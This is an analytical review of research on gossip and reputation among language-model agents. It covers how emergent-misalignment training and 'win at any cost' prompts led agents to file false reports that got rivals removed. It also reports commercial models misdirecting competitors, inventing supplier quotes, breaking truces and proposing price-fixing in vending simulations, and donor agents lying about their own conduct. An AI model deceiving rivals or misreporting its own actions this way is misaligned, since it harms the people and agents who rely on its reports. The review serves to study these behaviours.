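In the endless donation game, most models praised donors that gave. When donors refused, reasoning models mostly took a negative tone, while chat models mostly stayed neutral. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter refusal.

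This contrast rests on only a few models. Each model made 180 donor decisions across its five runs, so the published rates of giving imply about 97 refusals among the four chat models. About 71 of these came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The reasoning models refused about 108 times, and all but about four refusals came from Kimi-K2 and Qwen3. DeepSeek Reasoner always gave, so its agents had no refusals to report. The neutrality of "chat models" may therefore come mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

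The difference almost disappeared in the two-way game. Reasoning models used negative tones in 42.6% of their messages about defectors, and chat models in 38.2%. Judging by the cooperation rates in the endless version of this game, reasoning models defected about 86 times and chat models about 198 times. With samples of that size, the 4.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Both groups were neutral or positive about defectors more often than negative. One possible reason is that reporters who had just defected too were less inclined to condemn their partners. Zhu and colleagues do not separate the messages by what the reporter had done.

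Agents were harsher towards a "greedy" agent that Zhu and colleagues added, which always refused to give and never gossiped. Both chat and reasoning models described it mainly negatively, and the reasoning models were more severe. One DeepSeek Reasoner agent publicly condemned the greedy agent's "repeated defection". In its private reflection, the DeepSeek agent reasoned that criticism would deter future refusals and so raise its own long-term payoff.

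Politeness training evidently does not prevent models from criticising others. But ALIGN agents had to publish something and chose from a list with three negative tones, while RepuNet agents could stay silent. These differences in the prompts could explain much of the difference in tone. A direct test would show the same model the same bad conduct and change only the prompt.

The ALIGN prompt describes a neutral tone as an objective, matter-of-fact assessment, so a neutral reporter can still state plainly that the donor refused. That fact is enough for the audience to avoid the donor, even if the reporter expresses no disapproval.

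### False reports without an evident motive

Some ALIGN reports were wrong. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent called Jack refused to give, but the recipient, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, told everyone that Jack had cooperated and thanked him. In another, Jack gave, but a Qwen3 recipient reported that he had defected and advised others not to cooperate with him. Zhu and colleagues say that such reversals happened occasionally but do not give a rate.

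Neither recipient had an obvious reason to lie. The false praise may have been a misreading. In the printed template for the recipient's prompt in the donation game, the donor "paid a personal cost" to transfer units, and the amounts follow. If the program used the same sentence after a refusal, with zeros as the amounts, a weak model could easily have read it as describing a gift. That would not explain the false accusation, because Jack had paid 1 unit. Without the reasoning behind the two messages, we cannot tell whether either agent knew its report was false.

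These examples show why a confident tone is poor evidence of accuracy. The false accusation was detailed, condemned Jack strongly and appealed to the value of honest reporting. An agent that had never met Jack could not have told from its wording that it was false.

### Why missing criticism misleads

Suppose seller B cheats a quarter of its customers, and customers report half of their good deals but only a tenth of their bad ones. After 40 sales, 30 customers have had a good deal and 15 of them praise B. Ten have had a bad deal and one of them complains. Since 15 of the 16 reports are positive, a newcomer who takes them at face value will think B treats about 94% of its customers well, when the true figure is 75%.

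Silence from past customers can be a warning in such a market. Suppose one seller in five cheats every customer and the rest cheat nobody. As before, customers stay silent after 90% of bad deals and 50% of good ones. If a seller's only past customer has said nothing, the chance that the seller cheats rises from 20% to 31%. If three past customers have said nothing, it rises to 59%. But a newcomer can draw this conclusion only if it knows how many customers the seller has had and how often customers report good and bad deals.

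In RepuNet, agents that others gossiped about more often had better reputations, and the relationship was statistically significant in the energy-saving scenario. Silence about an agent was therefore informative here too, even though RepuNet has no step that lowers the score of an agent nobody mentions. Part of the relationship may be circular, since positive gossip raises the scores that make up a reputation.

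Unlike a false accusation, which harms its subject, a missing warning harms the subject's next partner. Silence also makes cheating safer, though in the donation-game example giving stayed worthwhile until about 90% of refusals went undetected. So if reporters criticised only 40% of refusers and others treated silence as a good record, agents would still have an incentive to give. But silence about the other 60% would expose many partners to a loss that a warning could have prevented.

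### Criticism that nobody requested

RepuNet and ALIGN both prompt agents to consider gossiping, so neither shows whether an agent would warn others unprompted. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* provides closer evidence, because agents who mentioned a teammate's cheating in their reports were accurately criticizing a peer. Only the two Claude models usually mentioned it, so a result from a single model, such as GPT-4o Mini in RepuNet, doesn't reliably predict how other models behave.

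A case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows that agents can reach a correct accusation by a faulty method. The researchers tried to manipulate two agents by emailing them a claim that their owner's account had been compromised. Both agents recognised the manipulation and refused to comply. One noted that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and urged it to distrust its established contacts. The agents then discussed the email on Discord and agreed that it was an attack.

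The two agents tried to confirm their judgement through the Discord account that the email said was compromised. The reply said that their creator still controlled the account, and both agents took this as proof, although an intruder could have given the same answer. Neither agent questioned the other's reasoning, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". Because both relied on the same account, hearing the accusation from both would have given a third agent little more evidence than hearing it from one.

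## Do agents make false reports to harm rivals?

In experiments, some language-model agents falsely accuse competitors to get rid of them. The clearest cases come from Ye and Steinhardt, who first trained or prompted the agents to behave badly. Commercial models without such training or prompting have also deceived rivals in business simulations, but mainly by giving them bad information rather than accusing them.

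### Three environments in which agents could report rivals

Ye and Steinhardt simulated three settings, each with rules adapted from a real policy. Every agent's prompt contained the rules and a goal, such as winning the most votes. An agent could act in the environment, send a private message, and report other agents for breaking the rules. To make a report, the agent named its target and gave a reason in its own words.

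- **Social media.** Groups of 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best or abstain, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Agents meet in random pairs and answer the same user request. Five simulated users vote, the winner gets 1 point, and a tie gives neither agent anything. A leaderboard shows who is ahead. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and forbid harmful content, deception and inaccuracy.
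- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can catch up to 100 a round and sees what everyone else caught. The stock regrows, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 100 fish remain. The rules come from a United Nations code and require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

In the simplest version, the platform immediately removed any agent that was reported, without checking the report, and the removed agent earned nothing from then on. There was no penalty for false reports. Agents could see who had been removed but not who had reported them, so they could not retaliate. In each round, an agent could report any number of rivals, but each only once. Runs lasted up to 15 rounds.

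### How the researchers made good and bad agents

Half of the agents in each run were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt produced bad agents in two ways.

The trained bad agents used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, after further training on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of these examples concerned rivals, markets or reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents in these runs received the same amount of extra training on sound advice and secure code, so extra training alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups. The prompts told both groups to follow the rules.

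To create the prompted bad agents, the researchers wrote instructions of three strengths and left the model's parameters unchanged. In the mildest version, they told agents to win by any means and disregard ethical limits, but did not mention reports. In a stronger version, they hinted that agents could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and in the strongest, they told agents outright to do so. The good agents in these runs had a prompt that stressed integrity and asked them to report the violations they saw.

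The prompted agents ran on a different version of Qwen3-Next, one that reasons at length before answering. Any differences between the trained and prompted agents could therefore be partly due to the model version.

### Which agents filed false reports

Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether each agent had broken a rule, based on what the agent had written and done. They counted a report as accurate if GPT-5 mini had flagged its target and as false otherwise, then compared the numbers of accurate and false reports per agent and round.

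In the social media and chatbot environments, the trained bad agents filed mostly false reports, and their share of false reports was far higher than the good agents'. In fishing, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Prompted agents given the mildest prompt filed only modestly more false reports than good agents in social media and chatbots, and they approached the trained agents' level only after a hint about misusing reports. In fishing, even the mildest prompt produced far more false reports than training did.

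The table shows how this affected enforcement. It compares how fast the platform removed agents that broke a rule during the run with how fast it removed those that never did. Random removal would give a value of 1. A value below 1 means the platform removed rule-followers faster than rule-breakers.

| How the bad agents were made | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unrelated bad material | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
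| Prompted to win at any cost | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Prompted with a hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Told outright to misuse reports | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

In the chatbot environment with trained bad agents, reports identified rule-breakers little better than a lottery would have. When agents were explicitly told to misuse reports, enforcement was worse than a lottery in all three environments.

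The counts of false reports are somewhat too high because the judge, GPT-5 mini, missed violations, so some true reports were counted as false. Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive judge, which used GPT-5.4 and read whole transcripts. GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the agents that the stronger judge classified as rule-breakers. Their counts imply that 13% of the agents GPT-5 mini cleared in social media had broken the rules, as had 28% in chatbots and 37% in fishing. This error affects good and bad reporters alike, so it is unlikely to explain the large gap between them.

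The count also misses some false reports. Because it depends only on the target, it treats an invented charge as accurate if the target had broken some other rule. A reporter that accuses everyone will therefore appear fairly honest in a group full of rule-breakers.

Good agents also made mistakes. Their rate of false reports stayed low, but even a few did damage under a rule that removed the target after a single report. In pilot runs of the chatbot environment, most of their mistakes were failures to report obvious violations by their opponents.

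### Why the trained agents were more accurate in fishing

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what each environment rewards. In social media and chatbots, an honest competitor takes as many votes as a dishonest one, so a reporter gains from removing either. In fishing, an agent that catches too many fish harms everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a good reason to report it.

The fishing rules show how large that reason is. The lake regrows fastest when it is half full, by 225 fish a round. Twenty agents sharing this equally can each take about 11 without shrinking the stock. An agent that takes 100 uses almost half of the regrowth, so removing it saves about nine times as many fish as removing an agent that keeps to its share.

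This explains why agents reported over-harvesters but not why they spared the others. Agents lost nothing by reporting, and removing even a moderate fisher left more fish for the rest. A purely self-interested agent would have reported every rival in every environment, but the trained agents were more selective. The agents with the mildest bad prompt came close to reporting every rival in fishing, where their false reports eliminated most of the group within three rounds.

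The payoff argument also applies less well to the chatbot environment than to social media. Each pair of chatbots competes for a single point, however many agents remain, so removing an average opponent does not raise an agent's expected reward, although removing an unusually strong one does. The trained agents still filed mostly false reports there. They may have been trying to improve their leaderboard rank, or acting on the assumption that having fewer rivals is better.

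One simpler explanation is that accurate reporting is easier where many agents break the rules. Among the agents that both judges assessed, GPT-5 mini flagged 31% as rule-breakers in social media, 56% in chatbots and 55% in fishing. If agents had picked their targets at random, about 69% of their reports would have been false in social media and 45% in fishing. That could explain part of the contrast between those two environments, but not the contrast between chatbots and fishing, where the shares of rule-breakers were almost the same.

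Agents in fishing could also see every catch, whereas a chatbot saw only its last opponent's answer. Easy access to evidence probably helped the bad agents report accurately in fishing. But the good agents seldom filed false reports in any environment, so the lack of evidence elsewhere did not force anyone to make false charges. On balance, the data support Ye and Steinhardt's view that the trained agents responded to incentives, though roughly and without careful calculation.

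### What the agents wrote about their motives

Before acting, each agent wrote out its reasoning, which other agents could not see. Ye and Steinhardt had the GPT-5.4 judge read 896 transcripts from social media, one per agent, and sort them into three groups. A transcript showed explicit abuse if the agent tied at least one report directly to gaining an advantage or removing a rival. A transcript was suspicious if a report came up in a competitive context but the agent did not state such a motive. All other transcripts, including those without any reports, formed the third group.

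Bad agents fell into the explicit and suspicious groups much more often than good ones. One bad agent reported a rival because the rival's post about a loudspeaker might draw customers away. Another reported an agent with a similar product and remarked that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only the trained bad agents reasoned explicitly about using reports to harm rivals.

These passages are strong evidence of motive but weaker evidence of deliberate fabrication. In the examples, the agents chose each target because it was a competitor and showed no interest in whether it had broken a rule, but they did not write that it was innocent. This is closer to the indifference to truth that Krueger and Osler attribute to chatbots than to deliberate lying, although the target loses its place either way.

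Agents probably acted from such motives more often than their written reasoning shows, because an agent can act on a motive without writing it down. In rare cases, the trained bad agents did more than file reports. Some sent messages asking others to report a third party, and a few threatened others with a report.

### Another model, more training and more rivals

Ye and Steinhardt found a similar result in another model family when they repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using the same training data. The trained bad agents again broke the rules in all three environments. They filed more false reports than accurate ones in the social media and chatbot environments, but their reports in the fishing environment were mostly accurate.

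Agents trained on 10,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code filed some false reports in the social media environment, and those trained on 20,000 filed more. Good agents filed more accurate reports as their own training data grew. With only 1,000 examples, neither group filed any reports, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to training too brief to produce coherent use of the report function.

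More rivals did not lead to more false reports. The rate stayed roughly flat when the researchers increased the number of agents from 16 to 64 in social media and chatbots, and showed no clear trend in fishing. The rate also did not change when social media agents saw 16 of their rivals' top posts instead of 4. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reporting may be worthwhile at any level of competition, or that the models may be too unsophisticated to adjust.

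Under the voting rule, a calculating agent would gain less from each false report in a larger group. If all 64 users vote, 16 agents average 4 votes each, and removing one raises the average for the rest by 6.7%. With 64 agents, removing one raises it by only 1.6%. But agents lose nothing by filing reports, so even the small gain would justify a false one, and a flat rate is compatible with both interpretations. Telling the two apart would require an experiment that penalized false reports.

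### Would ordinary models do the same?

Ye and Steinhardt's experiments show that a model can learn to misuse reports without any training on reports. They are much weaker evidence about how often deployed models would do so, because they had no baseline group of ordinary models. Every agent had received either extra training or a special system prompt, good or bad.

The runs with 1,000 training examples come closest to a test of the untrained model. Such brief training changes a model very little, so these agents should have behaved much like the original Qwen3-Next. They reported nobody. If the original model also reports nobody, then training on more examples led the agents to start reporting as well as making their reports dishonest. The researchers interpret the results differently, and they would need to run the untrained model to settle the question.

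The chatbot environment also encouraged reporting. Agents in the pilot runs rarely thought about reporting, so the researchers added a note to each round's prompt asking them to consider how to improve their standing and whether their last opponent had broken a rule that they should report. Good agents received the same note and remained mostly honest, so the note alone did not cause false reports. But it may have led the bad agents to see reporting as a way up the leaderboard.

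Ye and Steinhardt, however, cite research in which models became broadly misaligned by exploiting flaws in their training tasks, with no deliberately bad data, so a developer could produce such a model by accident. Bad agents also would not have to make up half the population to do harm. Under a rule that removes any agent after one report, a single bad agent could in principle remove all of its rivals in one round.

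An owner could also cause false reports on purpose. Under the mildest prompt, false reports rose modestly in two environments and very sharply in fishing, which suggests that the effect of demanding victory depends heavily on the setting. But even that prompt told agents to ignore ethics, an instruction few businesses would write. An ordinary instruction to maximise sales has not been tested in these environments.

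### Deceiving rivals in a vending-machine business

Vending-Bench Arena gives commercial models the more ordinary goal of making as much money as they can. It is a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Each agent operates a vending machine at the same location as its competitors.

According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 kept its own network of cheap suppliers secret, and that its rivals ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

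A supplier recommendation is a kind of gossip, because it tells one agent about an absent third party. In this case, the lie gained the overpriced supplier a customer and lost money for the rival that believed it. A competitor can therefore harm a rival either by telling others lies about it, as the bad agents did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, or by telling it lies about others, as Opus 4.6 did. A system that checks only for false accusations would miss the second method.

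Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports finding none of the earlier deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, which also took part in fewer price cartels than its predecessors. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

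Claude Opus 5 used the same tactic. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with rivals across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Newer models from the same developer are therefore not reliably more honest towards competitors and business partners.

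These tests show that unmodified models will deceive for profit in a simulation, which Ye and Steinhardt's experiments could not show. They provide less evidence about false accusations. The Opus 5 test let agents complain to management, but every complaint received the same automatic reply and had no other effect. Agents therefore gained nothing by falsely accusing a rival, and a model that didn't do so may have refrained only for that reason. Apart from the counts of cartels and broken truces, the evidence consists of single incidents, which cannot show how often agents lie.

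### Hostile language in competitive debates

Competition can also make unmodified models more hostile without making them lie about each other. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025), four commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debated a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the prompt described the debate as a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would be removed from the platform.

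A language model scored each contribution for flattery, alarmist or provocative language, exaggerated praise of one's own proposal, and aggression, which included mocking or belittling opponents. The table shows the combined scores, with higher values meaning more of this behaviour. The last column gives the scores when an additional model commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

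| Task | No pressure | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat of removal had its largest effect when no correct answer could settle the contest. This matters for gossip because a charge such as "B is unreliable" is also hard to verify, unlike a record of whether B delivered. The fair judge lowered the scores on all three tasks, but it also reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 20% to 10%.

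Boasting accounted for most of the rise, followed by alarmist language and then aggression towards opponents. Persuasive essays also became less truthful under the threat of removal, with their score for how well evidence supported their claims falling from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. These claims were about the essay's topic, not about the rivals.

A group of ten models scored lower under pressure than the group of four on every task. Because the larger group included six additional models, the difference could come from the models rather than the number of rivals. The result is still consistent with Ye and Steinhardt's finding that more competitors do not automatically bring worse behaviour.

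In the debates, unlike in gossip, every agent read everything the others wrote, so the target of an attack could reply in the next round. A report to a platform or to a rival's customers gives its subject no such chance. Ma and colleagues' aggression score also reflects how an agent spoke of its opponents, not whether its remarks were true. A model can belittle an opponent's proposal accurately, and a trained bad agent in the social media environment could file a false report politely.

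### Lying about one's own conduct

Zhu and colleagues found occasional false reports in ALIGN, but these are weak evidence of how agents treat rivals, because the recipients that wrote them were not competing with the donors.

A donor that reported on its own behavior would have a strong motive to lie. It could keep its 1 unit, claim to have given it, and remain in good standing with everyone who believed the report. Every refusal would then escape detection (d = 1 in the earlier calculation), so giving would never be worthwhile. Having the recipient write the report removes this motive, but the donor's reputation then depends on the recipient's motives.

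### How often people lie in gossip

People lie about others fairly often, even when they gain no money by it. The best measurements come from trust games, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the money is multiplied, and the trustee decides how much to return. The investor then sends a message about the trustee to the trustee's next investor.

In *Will Any Gossip Do?*, Fonseca and Peters (2017) had 288 people play 15 rounds of a trust game in groups of 12. Investors wrote messages stating how much they had sent, how much the trustee had returned, and whether the trustee multiplied money by three or by six. The true figures stayed on the screen while they typed. About 20% of messages contained at least one false item, and 53% of investors sent at least one such message.

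Carelessness accounts for only part of the false reports. In investors' messages to the experimenter, 4% of the individual items were wrong, compared with 11% to 12% in their messages to one another. If the 4% reflects typing errors and similar slips, roughly two thirds of the false items in messages between investors were deliberate.

The most common motive for lying was punishment. Among investors in the ordinary gossip condition who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated bad behaviour to punish untrustworthy trustees, 26% said they had exaggerated good behaviour as a reward, and only 16% said they had lied to compete with other investors. These percentages seem to come from a group of only 19 people, so they are rough, but the messages also suggest that investors lied to punish. When a trustee had returned no more than 10% of the money, 31% of messages made the trustee's behaviour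 look even worse than it was, compared with 10% to 15% for more generous trustees.

Peters and Fonseca added rivalry in a later experiment, reported in *Truth, Lies and Gossip*. They divided 320 people into 20 groups and split the investors in each group evenly between a red team and a blue team. In ten groups, each investor on the higher-earning team received a bonus of 5 Australian dollars and the other team received none. In the other ten, everyone received the same bonus regardless of team.

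| Investor's message went to | Lies when teams competed | Lies when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the same team | 20% | 21% |
| A member of the other team | 43% | 19% |

Agents lied in about one message in five even when nobody profited from it. Rivalry doubled the rate of lying, but only towards rivals, and even then most messages were true.

Peters and Fonseca distinguish two kinds of lie by their effect on the listener. An exaggeration makes a fair trustee look fairer or an unfair one look worse, which distorts the amounts but still steers the listener towards the right people. A misrepresentation makes a fair trustee look unfair or an unfair one look fair, which steers the listener towards the wrong people. The investors who explained their misrepresentations all said they wanted to harm the recipient of the message. Investors misrepresented trustees more to competitors than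 to their own team.

In a *Corrigendum* with revised figures, Peters and Fonseca (2020) report that such lies harmed investors when the trustee was fair. Investors earned less after a false message about a fair trustee than after a true one. The trustee also earned significantly less, despite being nobody's rival. When the trustee was unfair, investors' earnings did not differ significantly between true and false messages.

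People in this experiment lied to their rivals rather than about them, so their behavior is closer to Opus 4.6's supplier recommendations than to the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. The motives also differed. Many people lied to make sure that a bad partner got what they thought that partner deserved, whereas the trained bad agents, in the passages that Ye and Steinhardt reproduce, wrote about removing competition and not about fairness.

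### When lying about an enemy pays

A false accusation can help the accuser even if no platform removes the accused agent, because a damaged reputation makes that agent's statements less credible. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) builds this mechanism into a simulation whose agents follow mathematical rules and use no language model.

The agents meet in pairs and talk only about how honest some agent is. That agent may be absent or one of the two speakers. Each agent wants others to consider it honest and tells the truth with its own fixed probability. It keeps a list of friends and enemies. An agent that speaks well of it, compared with what others say, becomes a friend, and one that speaks badly of it becomes an enemy. When it lies, it praises its friends and speaks badly of its enemies.

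An agent benefits from attacking an enemy's reputation because listeners give more weight to agents they consider honest. Suppose A often lies and B becomes its enemy by truthfully warning C about it. If A can persuade C that B is dishonest, C will discount B's warnings, and A's reputation will recover without A changing its behavior. Liars therefore have the most reason to attack honest critics, who warn others about them.

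A lie can also backfire if it differs too much from what the listener believes, because the listener may conclude that the speaker is lying and think less of the speaker instead of the subject. Liars in the simulation therefore keep track of what each listener believes and depart from it only slightly. This makes it hard to ruin a well-known agent with one accusation and much easier to damage one the listener knows little about.

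The other risk is exposure, because most agents have a 10% chance of "blushing" when they lie, which reveals the lie to the listener. Such an agent has a 52% chance of blushing at least once if it tells seven lies, so telling many small lies is likely to make it lose credibility with somebody.

How much credibility an agent loses when caught lying depends on its record. The agents estimate a speaker's honesty by counting the honest and dishonest statements they believe it has made. A listener that starts out undecided and then counts eight honest statements and no lies estimates the speaker's honesty at 90%. One exposed lie lowers this to about 82%. For a stranger, the same lie lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%. An agent with a good reputation can therefore lie about an enemy occasionally and still be believed, while a newcomer can't.

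Enßlin and colleagues chose these rules partly for simplicity and warn that some effects may be artefacts of their choices. Under the rules, false accusations are risky because listeners compare a charge with what they already believe and a liar can lose credibility. Ye and Steinhardt's simplest platform had neither safeguard. It acted on even the most implausible charge and gave a reporter's claims as much weight after ten false reports as after none, so Ye and Steinhardt then tested rules that verify reports and track each reporter's reliability.

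## Do agents check or discount what they hear about others?

Language-model agents can discount a lie about someone when they have their own evidence or many reports to compare, but most believe and repeat a single witness's story when nobody else can refute it. These findings come from experiments that gave listeners very different ways to check what they heard.

### Four ways to check a report

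Suppose again that agent A tells agent C that seller B took A's money and delivered nothing. C can compare the accusation with its own dealings with B. It can also look for reports from B's other customers, ask A for evidence such as a delivery log, or consider what A would gain from lying.

A calculation shows how much these checks can matter. Suppose one seller in five cheats every customer and the rest cheat nobody. A disinterested customer accuses a cheat 90% of the time and, by mistake, an honest seller 10% of the time. If A is such a customer, its accusation raises the chance that B is a cheat from 20% to 69%. A second disinterested customer's accusation raises it to 95% if that customer dealt with B directly, but adds nothing if it only repeats A's. If A competes with B and would accuse an honest seller 50% of the time instead of 10%, its accusation raises the chance only to 31%. If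 B has ever delivered to C, the accusation must be false, because cheats in this example cheat everyone.

Three experiments exposed agents to lies or misleading messages and measured the effects. Zhu and colleagues attacked ALIGN with agents that refused to give and lied about the others. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) planted one liar in groups that had to pool what each member had seen. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a feed of social media posts arranged to suggest a rumour. The table shows which checks each experiment allowed.

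| Experiment | Own experience | Independent reports | Asking for evidence | Reporter's motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One meeting per pair in the main game | Yes, in a public log | No | Only by inference from the log |
| Yan and colleagues | Part of the events | Yes | Discussion, but no documents | No obvious motive |
| Hu and colleagues | None | Posts only seemed independent | No | Hidden |

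In RepuNet, agents that hear gossip rate the credibility of each message, but there is no record of which messages were true, so the accuracy of the ratings is unknown.

Researchers have done the least testing on whether agents ask for evidence. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that suspected an email was manipulative asked for evidence, but they asked the account that was in doubt. Agents on Moltbook sometimes pointed to something a reader could check, but it is unknown whether any reader did.

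### A defector that stays silent

Zhu and colleagues added to ALIGN a "greedy" agent that always refused to give and published nothing. Agents running on reasoning models criticised it after 92.2% of their encounters with it. Donors also gave to it less often than to ordinary agents.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents were less generous to the greedy agent over 30 encounters than over 8. The main donation game has nine agents, so in eight encounters the greedy agent meets each of the others once. A donor therefore has no earlier dealings with it and can recognise it only from what others have written. Thirty encounters would need a larger population or repeat meetings. If agents met the greedy agent repeatedly, their own memories would explain part of the decline.

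The result is good evidence that agents act on warnings but no evidence that they check them, because the greedy agent refused everyone and told no lies about its accusers. Donors also had a separate reason to refuse it. Because the greedy agent never published anything, giving to it earned no good report and refusing it risked no bad one. A self-interested donor that noticed this would keep its unit whatever it thought of the greedy agent's character.

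### Two defectors that lie for each other

The harder attack used two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. The ordinary agents had a higher average payoff than the two attackers with most of the eight models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that capable agents check public reports against each other, discount invented criticism and stop giving to attackers that keep refusing.

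A payoff gap is only an indirect measure of such checking, because ordinary agents could out-earn the attackers even if they were fooled in more than half of their encounters with them. This estimate assumes that the attackers replaced two of the nine agents in the main game, where every pair meets once and each agent is a donor four times, and it ignores discounting. If the seven ordinary agents gave to everyone, each would earn 11 units on average and each attacker 17.5. If they gave only to one another, they would earn 12 each and the attackers nothing. If they always gave to one another and sometimes to the attackers, they would stay ahead as long as they gave to the attackers less than about 65% of the time.

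Two liars among nine agents are also easy to outvote. Under the same assumptions, each ordinary agent is the subject of four reports, on average three from honest recipients and one from an attacker. The two attackers are the subjects of eight reports in total, seven of them from honest recipients. By the end of the game, an agent that counted good and bad reports would identify both attackers without judging anyone's honesty. Counting would fail only if at least half of an ordinary agent's partners were attackers, or early in the game, when the only report about an agent might be a lie.

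Agents could recognize lies about themselves. An agent that gave 1 unit to an attacker and then read in the public log that it had refused to give knew that the attacker was lying. It could then distrust everything else that attacker had written, including the attacker's praise for its partner. On average, each ordinary agent would be the subject of one such lie. Repeated encounters would not make the lies easy to spot if the attack kept the rule that no pair meets twice, because no donor could then remember how its present recipient had behaved.

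These attackers were unusually easy to detect because they lied about everyone, and their targets could read the lies. A seller that deals honestly, reports accurately on most of the market and lies only about its closest rival would reveal its dishonesty only to that rival. In Enßlin and colleagues' simulation, an agent with a good record could occasionally lie about an enemy and still be believed. ALIGN's agents have not yet faced such a selective liar.

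### When the accused can answer back

In ALIGN's main game, a donor cannot reply to what the recipient publishes. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which donors published their own accounts of what they had done, alongside the recipient's report. The audience could then see two contradictory messages about one encounter and had no record to show which was true. The table compares how often donors gave in the two versions and shows how often the donors' accounts were true.

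| Model | Giving, recipient reports only | Giving, donor also reports | True accounts by donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |
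| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models when donors can lie about themselves. Five of the eight models support this, but the other three did badly. LLaMA's donors gave in 15% of rounds and told the truth in 15%, as would happen if they always claimed to have given. Qwen3's donors never gave, but in 64% of rounds they claimed they had.

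In its private reasoning, one Qwen3 donor expected the recipient to contradict it, but thought that "future agents may weigh conflicting reports uncertainly". It was counting on the audience being unsure whom to believe. The lies earned nothing, since nobody in the Qwen3 groups gave. Even so, a right of reply helps cheats as well as the falsely accused, because a listener with two unsupported accounts may be unable to tell whether a denial is honest.

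### One liar among five witnesses

Yan and colleagues built 120 puzzles in which characters move an object. In one, Amelia moves a turnip from a green pantry to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. No character sees all three moves, but the characters' combined accounts establish where the turnip ended up. Five agents running on the same model each play one character. They read one another's testimony, discuss it in three public rounds, and vote privately on the object's final location.

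In the second round of discussion, the agents explicitly checked whether the timing of the accounts was consistent, whether the sources were independent, and what each witness could have seen. Each puzzle had exactly two witnesses to the last move, and in the deceptive version one lied and the other told the truth.

A run succeeded if at least three of the four agents other than the designated liar found the right location. This happened in 72.5% of runs when all the witnesses were honest and 14.2% when one lied. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority settled on the false location, and in the rest the group reached no agreement. All three models tested (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5) did much worse with a liar. Grok 4.5 was the best of the three with honest witnesses and the worst with a liar, so being good at pooling information did not make it good at rejecting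 false information.

The three agents who had not seen the last move mentioned both witnesses' testimony about equally often, but they endorsed the liar's location in about 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in only about 25%. About 85% of the final gap between the honest and deceptive versions was already present after the agents read the testimony and before they discussed it. Discussion hardly helped, and in the deceptive version it mostly turned undecided groups into wrong ones.

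This result is partly due to how the lies were designed. In 40 of the puzzles, the liar invented an extra move after the real last one. Hannah might say that the turnip later went back into the green bottle. Lucas's true statement that he put it in the pantry does not contradict this, so comparing the two accounts does not reveal the lie, and a careful human might also believe Hannah. Of the three kinds of lie, these invented moves did the most damage. The agents recovered best when the liar passed off an old report as a recent one, because they could check it against the order of events. The 14.2% figure therefore includes both lies that the agents could have caught and lies that would have fooled almost any listener.

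Yan and colleagues also limited the agents' reasoning, setting GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 to low effort and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to none. Longer reasoning might have led the agents to check more carefully, though research on rumours suggests that it can also do harm.

### A falsehood without its author

A liar that stays in the discussion can answer objections and repeat the lie. To separate the effect of the lie from that of the liar's participation, Yan and colleagues reran the puzzles on GPT-5.5 with one key witness removed before the discussion began. In one version the witness left no testimony, and in another it left false testimony.

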